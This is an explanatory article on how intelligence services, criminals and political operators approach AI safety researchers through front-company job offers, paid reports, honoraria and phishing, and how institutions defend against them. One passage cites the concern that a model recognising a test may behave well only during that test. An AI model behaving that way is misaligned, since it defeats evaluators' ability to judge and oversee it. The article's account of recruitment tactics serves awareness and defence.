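# Recruitment approaches and social engineering aimed at AI safety researchers, and how institutions defend against them

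## Why AI safety researchers are approached, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They test new models for dangerous abilities, look for ways models mislead users, and advise governments on rules. Like other specialists, they hear from strangers offering jobs, paid advisory work, speaking engagements and committee seats. Most of these offers are genuine, but some come from intelligence services, criminals or political operators who do not disclose what they want.

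Security specialists use the term social engineering for deceiving people into giving up information, access or money. NIST's *social engineering* entry, in the US standards agency's online glossary, gathers several official definitions. Some cover little more than tricking someone into revealing a password. The broadest also covers fraud and unauthorised access, and describes the deceiver associating with the target to gain their trust. That definition best fits the deception researchers face, which often starts as an ordinary professional exchange. An approach here means a first contact, and what follows it, by someone who does not openly state what they want. A request for comments on a draft is an approach if the sender is really after the reader's password, but a recruiter's cold email about a real vacancy is not.

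### Who the researchers are and what they hold

AI safety researchers work at universities, nonprofit research groups, government institutes, AI companies and outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test AI companies' models. Policy analysts at think tanks and advocacy groups are part of the same community because they work with the researchers and learn many of the same things.

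Few people work on AI safety. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and about 500 in governance and policy for 2025, counting only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts several thousand people by including researchers at the large AI companies and in academia.

| Where they work | What they may hold |
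|---|---|
| Universities | Unpublished results, research code, newly found ways past a model's safeguards |
| Nonprofit research groups | The same, and knowledge of funding plans and of who works with which company |
| Outside evaluators | Early access to unreleased models, test results before publication, companies' internal information |
| Government institutes | Early access to models, findings that bear on national security, draft standards |
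| AI companies | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, safety plans, release dates |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Draft policy, officials' private views, introductions to people in government |

Outside government, little of this is likely to be classified. It is privileged information, which means non-public information, classified or not, that a person holds through work or trust. All of these people also have their colleagues' trust, and the field is so small that one person's contacts may include a good part of it.

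### Three grades of evidence

Public evidence about approaches to AI safety researchers varies in how directly it concerns them. In direct cases, the sender targeted people who work on AI safety or AI policy. For example, *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a phishing campaign against US AI policy experts by a group called TA419. Neighbouring cases involve similar professionals, such as congressional staff, aerospace engineers or people who hunt for software flaws. Inference applies either kind of case, or general official guidance, to people whom no public case mentions.

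Plenty of AI safety researchers fit all three of the following official descriptions of people at risk. *Cyber security high risk individuals*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, includes academics with access to sensitive information among those who may interest foreign states. *Guidance For High-Profile Individuals*, from the centre's New Zealand counterpart, covers academics and advisers with expertise in a field of geostrategic interest, and gives advanced research as an example. *Personal safety and security high risk individuals*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, lists a public stance on a contentious issue as a warning sign. Fitting these descriptions is a reason for care, but it doesn't establish that anyone has approached these researchers.

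Cases are graded by their target, regardless of how firmly the sender has been identified. The TA419 campaign is direct evidence, but Proofpoint calls the group only "China-aligned" and does not link it directly to the Chinese government (Otto, 2026, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*). Some neighbouring cases, by contrast, have a named suspect and a court file. Direct cases are concentrated among policy analysts, advocates and people connected with AI companies. For technical researchers at nonprofits, the argument relies much more on neighbouring cases and inference.

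### What the senders want, and who they are

People who make approaches want information, account access, money or influence, and often more than one. The UK government warns elected representatives and those who work with them that outsiders may be interested in their access to information, ability to shape policy or opinion, or relationships with others, all of which safety researchers also have to some degree.

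Of those who approach researchers for information, states are the best documented. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), lists academics and think tank employees among those whom Chinese military intelligence tries to recruit through fake consultancies. In May 2026 a purported Singaporean consultant reportedly offered a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for information about the committee's work and US foreign policy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, groups this with Chinese recruitment operations, though the consultant's identity has not been established (FDD 2026). The case is quite closely related to the targeting of AI safety researchers, since AI policy analysts deal with the same committees.

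The nearest parallel for technical researchers dates from January 2021, when Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government were courting individual security researchers, according to The Verge. Google did not say what the hackers wanted, but their targets worked on software vulnerabilities, so a plausible aim was to learn about unpublished flaws. AI safety researchers may have similar knowledge, such as an unpublished way past a model's safeguards.

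Attackers usually want access to an account as a means to one of the other aims. A researcher's mailbox contains years of correspondence, and whoever controls it can write to colleagues under a name they trust. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that in May 2024 fewer than ten people tied to one leading US AI organisation received an AI-themed email meant to install malware on their devices. Proofpoint attributed the email to a Chinese-speaking group, which does not establish who the group worked for. The following year, suspected Chinese hackers impersonated the chair of a US House committee in emails to government agencies, law firms, think tanks and others concerned with trade talks. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reported that the committee confirmed the attempt.

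Criminals mostly want money, and they may see a safety researcher as just another professional with a salary and a university login. ITPro's *Universities a 'huge target' for nation-state attackers, warns NCSC* quotes an earlier British warning that states steal university data for strategic gain, while criminals commit fraud, sell stolen material or hold it for ransom. The recipient of a first email can rarely tell whether it came from a state or a criminal.

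Attempts at influence are easier to overlook, because the target loses nothing visible. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to report for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email offered only written questions and already gave the article's full title. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no trace of such a reporter at Acutus. The site's public code contained fields for an "AI interviewer", and a detection tool classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as wholly AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. The request was apparently meant to collect quotations from real experts for articles that favoured particular interests.

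This is a direct case, but the sender is disputed. Johnston traced the site to a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, whose client list includes a consultancy with ties to Leading the Future, a political fund (super PAC) financed mainly by OpenAI's president and the investment firm a16z. Johnston inferred the last step, from the consultancy to the fund's money, and is a party to the dispute, having accused the same network of running an anonymous account against critics. The publication Obsolete presents the payment as established but credits Johnston with the discovery, so it adds no independent support. Leading the Future and OpenAI have both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Companies and political interests are hard to separate in such a chain because each intermediary can plausibly deny knowing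 what the next one did.

### Are they attractive targets?

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) was a forerunner of the argument that AI safety researchers are targeted. At the time, Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance. They expected governments to come to see highly general AI as strategically important, and state hackers to target the organisations building it. They argued that these organisations would struggle to defend themselves because their systems depend on so many people, laptops and pieces of third-party software, and people are usually the weak point. Their list of likely targets included groups that research AI governance. This was a forecast, and their examples of successful attacks came from drone makers, Twitter and the chipmaker Nvidia, not from AI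 safety.

Applied to safety researchers, the argument has three premises:

1. They hold access or information that outsiders value.
2. Their work rewards openness to strangers.
3. Their employers are often small and lightly defended.

If all of these hold, deceiving a researcher is a cheap way to get something valuable.

AI companies now give outside evaluators more access to their models and internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but then seemed to have no special access for some time, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers),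 and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outside testers need even deeper access, including to the inner workings of models, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. If companies agree, evaluators will hold more non-public information.

Few people have such access, though, and seldom for long. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, according to the dates miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and that they refer to it by an animal codename.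 So the premise is strong for a few dozen people at certain moments (the number is a guess) and much weaker for the average member of the field.

Safety researchers can hold valuable information even if most safety work eventually becomes public, as METR notes much of its own work on methods and tasks does. An adversary who can wait a month for a paper has little reason to pay for a draft, but timing can matter a great deal when the work concerns an unreleased model or a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. Published papers also leave out most of what their authors know about companies' plans and officials' doubts. Intelligence services collect in bulk, and the Five Eyes agencies warn in *Safeguarding Our Secrets* that even unclassified information can be combined with more sensitive reporting into a fuller picture. A researcher who publishes everything promptly and advises nobody has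 little to offer an adversary seeking information, but can still be targeted through their email, finances or reputation.

Researchers' openness to strangers is harder to document. Collaborations, peer reviews and invitations often begin with an email from someone the researcher has never met, and a researcher who ignored them all would miss opportunities. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, has warned staff about scam messages that come from personal-looking Gmail addresses, with subject lines that imitate ordinary questions about the recipient's research. A more serious case in a related field ran from 2017 to 2021. Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state aerospace and defence company, posed as a colleague in emails to NASA scientists, Air Force engineers and university researchers and asked for software and source code. Many replied without hesitation, according to UT Austin's *When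 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026), which draws on federal court documents. The case is evidence of trust in colleagues more than of openness to strangers.

The premise probably holds for scientists in general, so it helps explain why an approach to a safety researcher might work, but not why someone would choose a safety researcher over a geophysicist. Parts of the field are also less open than most of academia. New staff at METR, for example, practise responding to sensitive questions.

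There is better evidence that AI safety employers are small than that they are lightly defended. EA Crux Project reports 600 technical staff across 68 organisations, an average of about nine each, though some groups are surely much larger. But small groups can defend themselves well. METR accepts only phishing-resistant logins, controls which programs its computers may run, and tests its security at least once a year. It has unusually good reasons to, since companies could withdraw access to their models after a leak. A nine-person group without such access has less reason to spend money on security, and probably spends less. Even a careful employer mainly protects the accounts it manages, and NCSC cautions that attackers may see personal accounts and devices as easier targets.

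A remaining objection is that an adversary would gain more from the AI companies themselves. This is plainly right for model weights, because an outside evaluator normally uses a model without receiving a copy. There is also evidence of spying inside the companies. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a recorder had been hidden in a conference room and accused an employee of planting it, although Bhutia (2026) notes in *Espionage Comes For AI* that no proof ties the employee to a foreign government.

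However, the companies have become harder to break into. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that Anthropic's security team had two part-timers in 2022 and said it had grown to a few dozen people by February 2024. Ladish still judged the leading companies unable to stop a determined state. Ladish also described how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure firms in the project and moving from those to others. If attacks on AI companies follow the same pattern, better security at the companies will make their partners more attractive targets.

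An incident in April 2026 partly fits the pattern. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at hacking, on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the credentials of a fellow member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). That article and Fortune's (2026) both rely on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. An evaluator's login apparently gave access to a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public, but the reports describe no deception of the contractor's employee, so this looks like insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it, rather than social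 engineering.

An adversary who wants to know how Washington will treat chip exports, or what officials think of military uses of AI, can learn more from the analysts who advise officials than from AI companies. TA419 raised both subjects in its emails. One email invited experts to contribute to a report on export controls, and another, sent under the name of a senior Anthropic employee, asked a think tank analyst about the military's use of Claude, as Otto reported.

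## Job and consulting offers from front companies

Investors, consultancies and think tanks often pay specialists to write short reports, and intelligence services have copied the practice for at least a decade. They use a front company, also called a "cover company" in official warnings, which is a firm, think tank or charity that exists to hide who is making the offer. The front company advertises for analysts or writes to them directly, pays for a report or two on a harmless subject, and then asks for privileged information. Some of the analysts it hires never learn who they are writing for.

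Almost all the published cases concern government staff, soldiers and policy specialists, so for AI safety researchers they are neighbouring evidence.

### Honest recruiters, fraudsters and expert networks

An honest recruiter may also write unprompted and praise the candidate. But an employer is hiring for the candidate's skill, and it normally identifies itself before any work begins. ClearanceJobs, a US job site for people with security clearances, says that legitimate employers also generally explain who their clients are. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* that fake recruiters may complete hiring and payment in a few weeks, while a real employer might take several months. Speed is a weak sign in AI safety, where small organisations can hire quickly.

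A front company pays its recruits, selects them for what they may know, and can keep the relationship going for years. Criminals who post fake jobs, by contrast, usually want money or identity documents. They contact almost anyone and eventually ask for a fee or bank details. A researcher who has learned to watch for requests for money may therefore not suspect a front company.

Commercial expert networks are much harder to tell apart from front companies. These businesses connect investors and consultancies with specialists, often for a paid hour-long conversation. They may withhold the client's name for an innocent reason, for example because an investor does not want rivals to know which industry it is studying. A reputable network tells its specialists not to share confidential information.

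A case study by the defence contractor Lockheed Martin shows how hard it can be to tell whether a consulting offer comes from an intelligence service. In April 2023 someone offered one of the company's employees paid consulting for an unnamed market research firm interested in reducing the cost of making fighter jets. This person was the fourth foreign national to contact the employee. The LinkedIn profiles behind the offers used stock pictures, and Lockheed Martin could not establish whether the people really worked for the consultancy they named. The FBI interviewed the employee, who later resigned. Even so, the case study marks "intelligence interest" with a question mark.

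### The five stages

The domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries published *Safeguarding Our Secrets* on 3 June 2026, according to UK Defence Journal. It divides the recruitment method into five stages: first contact, interview, trial report, requests for privileged information, and payment. It mainly describes what the recruiters do, so any account of what each side gains or gives up along the way is partly inference.

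Recruiters first post adverts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank the résumés they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Each application gives them a career history and contact details, though many AI safety researchers already publish most of this on their own websites. Recruiters also learn that the applicant wants outside work. Because applicants are the ones asking for something, it is awkward for them to question the employer closely.

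If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter conceals their identity and may ask about the applicant's contacts in government. An outside evaluator might instead be asked which AI companies their team works with and who runs the tests. The recruiter can also ask questions that reveal the applicant's motives. According to the court record of Dickson Yeo, a recruiter discussed below, Chinese intelligence officers advised asking whether targets were unhappy at work, had money troubles or had children to support.

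The recruiter then asks for a trial report on a broad subject, such as China's relations with another country or international trade, which the applicant can probably write from public sources. The recruiter learns how well the applicant writes, how much they volunteer beyond the question, and perhaps whether they mention the work to their employer. The applicant has now accepted work from an unknown client, possibly without telling anyone. An AI safety researcher might not find the request strange, since paid work tests are common in the field's hiring.

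If the report is acceptable, the recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information for the next one. Even a request that yields nothing useful shows the recruiter how far the writer will go. At some point the conversation also moves to a supposedly more secure platform, typically an encrypted messaging app, where the job site's moderators can no longer see the exchange or protect the writer. By then the writer may have passed on something told to them in confidence. An analyst quoted in the US Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees* says that recruiters build credibility first and change the subject slowly, so a relationship already exists before anything feels suspicious. Moving to an encrypted app is weak evidence of a scam by itself, because many researchers use one for ordinary work.

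Recruits receive a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report, often from a stranger's account. The first payment therefore probably arrives before the most serious requests, although the agencies list payment as the last step. The recruiter learns from it that the recruit responds to money and where to send more. The recruit now has a payment to explain if they decide to report what has happened.

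Real approaches may skip stages or take them in a different order. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes two supposed consultancies that wrote to ICIJ reporters after they published an investigation into China's repression of dissidents abroad. One sender used the name William Harrison and claimed to work for a firm in Singapore, but when the conversation moved to WhatsApp, the account showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. The other claimed to represent a New York firm and soon sent a link to a document for comment. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal files, so the sender may have been more interested in gaining access to an account than in getting a report.

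### Why fragments are worth paying for

Yeo's case suggests how an intelligence service might use the scraps of unclassified information a researcher could offer, though researchers may reasonably doubt that anyone would pay for them. More than once, all of Yeo's Chinese contacts gave him the same question, and he concluded that a central authority in Beijing was sending research questions to different parts of the intelligence service. If he was right, someone there receives many partial answers to one question from people who do not know of each other. Agreement among the answers would make a rumour more credible, and recruiters could ask follow-up questions about any differences.

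Suppose an evaluator at an AI company mentions being too busy to meet until the middle of the month, a contractor there complains about a cancelled holiday, and a policy analyst says the company will brief officials in the same fortnight. None of them has disclosed the release date of a new model, but someone who heard all three could make a good guess. Details like these also make the next approach more convincing, because a recruiter who knows a project's nickname or a team's complaints can pass for someone with inside knowledge.

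A writer who consults only published papers gives away much less. The recruiter has still found someone who accepts commissions and delivers on time.

### An offer seen from the target's side

In *Has foreign intelligence taken over job web sites?*, the policy analyst Paul Saunders describes receiving one such approach by email after an international speaking engagement. The sender claimed to represent a foreign energy and climate firm and asked about hiring Saunders to write analytical papers on issues of interest to the firm's clients. Nothing about the request was unusual, and Saunders asked for more information.

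The first real warning came when the recruiter answered that the firm wanted material from private sources in Saunders's network, not work based on what anyone could find on the internet. In effect, the firm was offering to pay for what people told Saunders in confidence. Those people would never learn that their remarks had gone to a client, and would have no chance to refuse.

Saunders then suggested a phone or video call, and the recruiter deflected. A call would have let Saunders compare a voice, and perhaps a face, with the name. Unlike this recruiter, those in the Five Eyes description sometimes hold online interviews, so agreeing to a video call would not have shown that the firm was legitimate.

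The recruiter also refused to say anything about the clients. Saunders was to write a paper, do further research to answer follow-up questions, and earn more as the work improved. Follow-up questions are normal in consulting, but with private sources and an anonymous client, each paper would have let an unknown person direct what Saunders asked colleagues and officials.

Saunders worried that it was paranoid or vain to suspect spies were behind the offer, but asked a more experienced friend, then declined and gave the correspondence to the FBI. It is not known whether anyone investigated, and the sender remains unidentified. It could have been a foreign intelligence service or a careless business selling inside information to investors. Saunders points out that a legitimate investment adviser would probably avoid such requests, because trading on non-public information can break securities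 law. Refusing was sensible under either explanation.

### From one recruiter to networks of websites

Jun Wei (Dickson) Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. The details come from the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo agreed was accurate, so they are much more reliable than an accusation in a press release.

Yeo was himself recruited through paid writing. In 2015, as a doctoral student in public policy, he gave a presentation in Beijing on South-East Asian politics. People claiming to represent Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. They wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt".

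In 2018 one of them told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. He gave it the name of a prominent US consulting firm and received more than 400 résumés. By his account, 90% came from US military and government staff with security clearances. He forwarded the ones he thought would interest his handler. He also looked for people on a professional networking site. Once he had contacted a few, its algorithm kept suggesting more, and he checked the suggestions almost every day.

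The agreed statement describes three Americans who wrote reports for Yeo: a civilian who worked on the F-35B fighter, an army officer at the Pentagon and a State Department employee. The officer believed that the reports were for clients in South Korea and other Asian countries. One report covered how a US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, an ordinary subject for a foreign affairs magazine. Yeo's handler hoped to turn the officer into a permanent source of classified information. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, planning to ask the officer for classified information and reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. Law enforcement officers stopped him at the airport and later arrested him. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

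None of the three is known to have worked on AI. But in a hotel room in China, a handler asked Yeo for non-public information about the US Department of Commerce, AI and the trade war. So Chinese intelligence was seeking information about AI through Yeo by 2019.

The next case is less certain. On 6 February 2025, as the Trump administration was dismissing large numbers of federal staff, a Craigslist advert offered jobs to "Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". It led to the site of Wavemax Innov, supposedly a nonprofit research organisation in Singapore. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) traced the site to a network of five companies, of which only Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese internet services firm, seemed to be real. For about three months, a single server hosted all five companies' websites and nothing else. The Wavemax site copied much of its code from a New Jersey roofing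 company, including a mention of roof repairs that was left on the homepage, and took a line about independence from political and commercial pressure from the think tank RAND.

FDD calls the network a likely Chinese intelligence operation. Its technical evidence strongly suggests that the same people built the sites. The evidence of an intelligence purpose is weaker, because it relies largely on similarities to earlier operations, and FDD notes that a web developer such as Smiao could easily build sites for other firms. Vicens (2025), reporting for Reuters in *Secretive Chinese network tries to lure fired US federal workers*, could not determine whether the companies had links to the Chinese government or had recruited any former federal staff. One of their adverts showed more than 200 applications on LinkedIn.

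Max Lesser, the FDD analyst who found the network, told Reuters that it was part of a wider network targeting "former government employees and AI researchers". The published evidence about AI researchers is slight. Dustrategy, a supposed headhunting firm in the network, listed an AI researcher among the "case studies" on its website, which were gone by 18 March 2025. The listing suggests that someone was interested in recruiting AI specialists, but it is not evidence that they contacted any or cared about safety research in particular.

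On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, the FBI seized 13 web domains that the Justice Department tied to suspected Chinese agents. According to the FBI's affidavit, the operators had been creating fake consultancies since November 2023. They advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on sites including Upwork and Wellfound, a job board popular with start-ups, and used contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look legitimate. Two of the seized sites belonged to supposed peace foundations. The deception was sometimes careless, with one site using the names of characters from the comedy film *Anchorman*.

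The affidavit describes seven unnamed recruits, according to Lybrand's CNN report, *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*. The operators asked them for papers on subjects such as US-China relations and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and pressed them for exclusive or inside information. It is unclear whether anyone passed on classified material. These allegations were made to support a seizure and have not been proven at trial, and the operators have denied that any foreign government was involved.

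Seizing a domain does not stop the people behind it. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) reports that in 2024 the operators of a Russian influence campaign rebuilt their websites within 24 hours of a US seizure. In July 2026, FDD described another case, in which one flagged website led to a broader network.

### The 20,000 figure and China's response

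In 2023 Ken McCallum, then head of the British security service MI5, said that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in the United Kingdom online, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. Probably far fewer people replied, wrote a report or disclosed anything.

MI5's earlier figure of at least 10,000 British nationals over five years covered fake LinkedIn profiles linked to hostile states in general, according to HSToday, so comparing later figures with it does not show that approaches had doubled. The German and French figures reported by FDD, at least 10,000 and more than 4,000 people respectively, also describe targeting or attempted contact. There is apparently no comparable count for AI researchers.

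Luke de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators critical of China, told The Times that one or two replies to tens of thousands of messages would make the effort worthwhile. The article, *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, followed a November 2025 MI5 alert about approaches to members of Parliament. That alert concerned China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *MI5 Warns Lawmakers That Chinese Spies Are Trying to Reach Them*, while the Five Eyes bulletin concerns military intelligence. If both attributions are right, more than one Chinese service uses headhunters and cover companies.

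China rejects the accusations. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* (2026), Mao answered a question about the Five Eyes warning by saying it was "ironic" for the alliance to accuse China of spying when it had long conducted espionage all over the world. Vicens reported that after the FBI seizure, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the alleged espionage threat "entirely fabricated". In 2025, the embassy had said that China was unaware of the companies in the Smiao network, and the foreign ministry had earlier denied any knowledge of Yeo's case.

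Mao responded by accusing the Five Eyes countries of spying. They do spy on a large scale, but that is irrelevant to who placed the job adverts. The denial in Yeo's case is hard to believe because Yeo admitted in court to working for Chinese intelligence and described the meetings in detail. The denials about the 2025 and 2026 networks are harder to dismiss because the published evidence does not show which officials, if any, gave the orders.

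### When the consultancy is real

Suppose that a consultancy has a real office, experienced staff and satisfied customers. A market research company, acting for a client it does not name, hires the consultancy to find out how outside evaluators test AI models for hacking ability. The consultancy's staff write to an AI safety researcher in good faith, unaware that the unnamed client is an intelligence service.

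The consultancy exists to make money, not to hide anyone, so it is not strictly a front company. Its staff believe what they say, but the final client is still using them to approach the researcher, and has deceived the consultancy as well as the researcher.

Parts of this example have real counterparts. MI5 told The Times that targets begin by producing reports for Chinese companies, "some genuine, others fictitious". The FBI believes the people running the 13 seized sites acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government. A man listed as an employee of RiverMerge Strategies, another company in the Smiao network, told Vicens that an acquaintance from a networking event in China was paying him to post its job adverts. He knew his two contacts only as "Eric" and "Will". Canada's edition of *Safeguarding Our Secrets* notes that recruiters may also hide their affiliation so that their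 targets can plausibly deny knowing about it.

A researcher who looks into the consultancy in this example will find nothing wrong, because it has none of the cloned websites or invented staff that exposed other firms. That leaves the question of who wants the information and what they are asking for. If the consultancy knows its client but has promised not to name it, it can at least rule out a government or a rival AI company, and it takes some responsibility if that turns out to be false. It cannot honestly give any such assurance if it doesn't know who the client is.

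Refusing all work for unknown clients would rule out a lot of honest consulting. The client's identity matters less if the report summarises published papers, since the researcher could post the same text online. It matters a great deal if the report requires a judgement that the researcher would not share with everyone. If the client wants unpublished test results or a colleague's private views, the researcher should refuse even when the client is who it claims to be, because even an honest investor has no right to that information.

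Not knowing who the client is may also be a poor legal defence. In March 2026 an Australian jury convicted Alexander Csergo, a Sydney business consultant, of reckless foreign interference. According to AP's *Australian jury convicts Sydney business consultant over deals with suspected Chinese spies* (2026), the jury found that Csergo should have suspected that two people he knew only as Ken and Evelyn worked for China's Ministry of State Security. Evelyn had contacted him on LinkedIn, claiming to be from a Chinese think tank, and AAP reported that he was told the think tank wanted information that was not public. According to Newsday, his lawyers argued that he had used open sources, and he had lied to the pair about interviewing several people, including former prime minister Kevin Rudd.

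Csergo dealt directly with the people he should have suspected, so the verdict does not settle what would happen to a researcher whom an honest consultancy had unknowingly misled. Other countries' laws also differ. But that researcher would have much the same reason for suspicion if the consultancy asked for non-public information on behalf of someone it could not identify.

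## Honoraria and what the payment does

An honorarium is a fee paid outside a salary for a talk, review, report or advice. Researchers often receive honoraria for honest work, so the offer alone does not look strange. A recruiter can use the fee to get the target's attention, make an odd request look like business and leave the target feeling obliged. Payments can also reward each step towards more sensitive material, and they can create a record that the recruiter might later use to pressure the target. The published cases contain good evidence that payments are used as rewards, but very little that payment records are used as threats.

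### A $10,000 offer

The fullest public account of such an offer concerns the House China committee aide. The New York Times (2026) reported it in May 2026, using transcripts and recordings from the committee. The first email arrived on 17 December 2025. A man calling himself Chris Chen, supposedly of a Hong Kong firm named NimbusHub Strategic Consulting, wanted "expert consultation and viewpoint exchange". He offered $10,000 in total for a phone call every other week over a three-month trial, and repeatedly offered to send $2,000 in advance.

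The aide told his bosses, who decided to keep Chen talking and record the calls. Chen asked about manufacturing in Vietnam and Mexico, rare-earth minerals, and how close the aide was to the committee's chairman. Days after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Chen also asked about American plans for that country. After about two months the committee referred the matter to the FBI, and in late February the aide broke off contact without having taken any money.

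NimbusHub was almost certainly a front company. Its website still contained Latin filler text, and a Times reporter who visited its Hong Kong address found no trace of it. FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) reports that, a month before Chen wrote, FDD researchers had identified the firm's site as part of a network of more than 100 suspicious domains.

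It is less certain who ran the firm. The committee concluded that Chen was probably a Chinese intelligence officer or contractor, and the Chinese embassy denied any espionage. FDD also says OpenAI linked NimbusHub to Chinese intelligence activity. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports only a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment" behind a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that drafted emails in the firm's name.

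### What the offers pay

Most documented offers are smaller. The Five Eyes agencies describe offers of a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and add in *Safeguarding Our Secrets* that recruiters may offer more for increasingly sensitive information. One of the two supposed consultancies that wrote to ICIJ reporters offered $300 for "professional analytical and commentary articles", without specifying a subject, plus "unlimited bonuses" based on quality and clients' feedback. ICIJ reports no sum from the other firm.

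Two US court cases show how much such payments can add up to. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, sold military documents to someone who claimed to live in Hong Kong and work for a geopolitical consulting firm. He received about $42,000, according to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), and pleaded guilty later that year. Thomas Pauken, an American living in China, met potential sources for China's Ministry of State Security and passed on their reports. According to the Justice Department's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026), a handler he knew as "Cathy" paid him at least $100,000 over seven years, or about $14,000 a year.

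| Who received the offer | What the money was for | Sum | Who was paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee aide | Fortnightly calls for three months | $10,000, with $2,000 in advance | Probably Chinese intelligence, but unproven |
| ICIJ reporters | Articles on an unstated subject | $300, plus bonuses | Unidentified |
| Recruits in the Five Eyes bulletin | Reports | A few hundred to several thousand dollars each | Chinese military intelligence, according to the agencies |
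| Korbein Schultz | A report, then military documents | $200 at first, about $42,000 in all | An unnamed contact in China |
| Thomas Pauken | Meeting sources and passing on their reports | At least $100,000 | China's Ministry of State Security |

Pauken was also involved in a second $10,000 offer, separate from Chen's. According to an FBI affidavit, he offered that sum as a bonus to a Trump administration employee in a Washington hotel in February 2026. The Daily Wire's *American Journalist Charged in Anti-CCP Espionage Sting* describes the encounter as an apparent FBI sting.

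The Five Eyes bulletin lists PayPal, Payoneer, Zelle, Skrill, Wise, Western Union, e-transfers and cryptocurrency as payment methods. Many honest freelancers receive money from abroad through the same services, so the choice of service reveals little. It is more suspicious if the payer's name matches neither the firm nor anyone the recruit has dealt with. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that the operators of the 13 websites the FBI seized allegedly used payment accounts under false names. Even a mismatch may be innocent, since some firms pay their freelancers through an outside payroll company.

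Honest work pays similar amounts. Universities tend to cover a visiting speaker's travel and may add a few hundred dollars, or a few thousand for a well-known name. Expert networks typically pay a few hundred dollars an hour, and specialists in demand can charge more than $1,000. These figures are rough because no public price list exists. Journals, however, usually don't pay peer reviewers, so a stranger who offers money for a journal review is unusual.

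By these standards, a few hundred dollars for a report is normal, and low if the report takes two days. Chen's offer comes to about $1,500 a call, assuming six or seven calls. That is a lot, but an investor might pay as much for an hour with a leading specialist. Unlike the specialist, the aide would have been selling what he had learned in a public job.

### What a fee does for the sender

A researcher with a full inbox may ignore a stranger's questions about how evaluators work, but will probably read an offer to pay for the answers. The NimbusHub drafts found by OpenAI promised performance bonuses, referral rewards and relaxing, confidential work, but were vague about what the work was. A referral reward also gives the recipient a reason to pass the offer on to colleagues. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone had sent these drafts.

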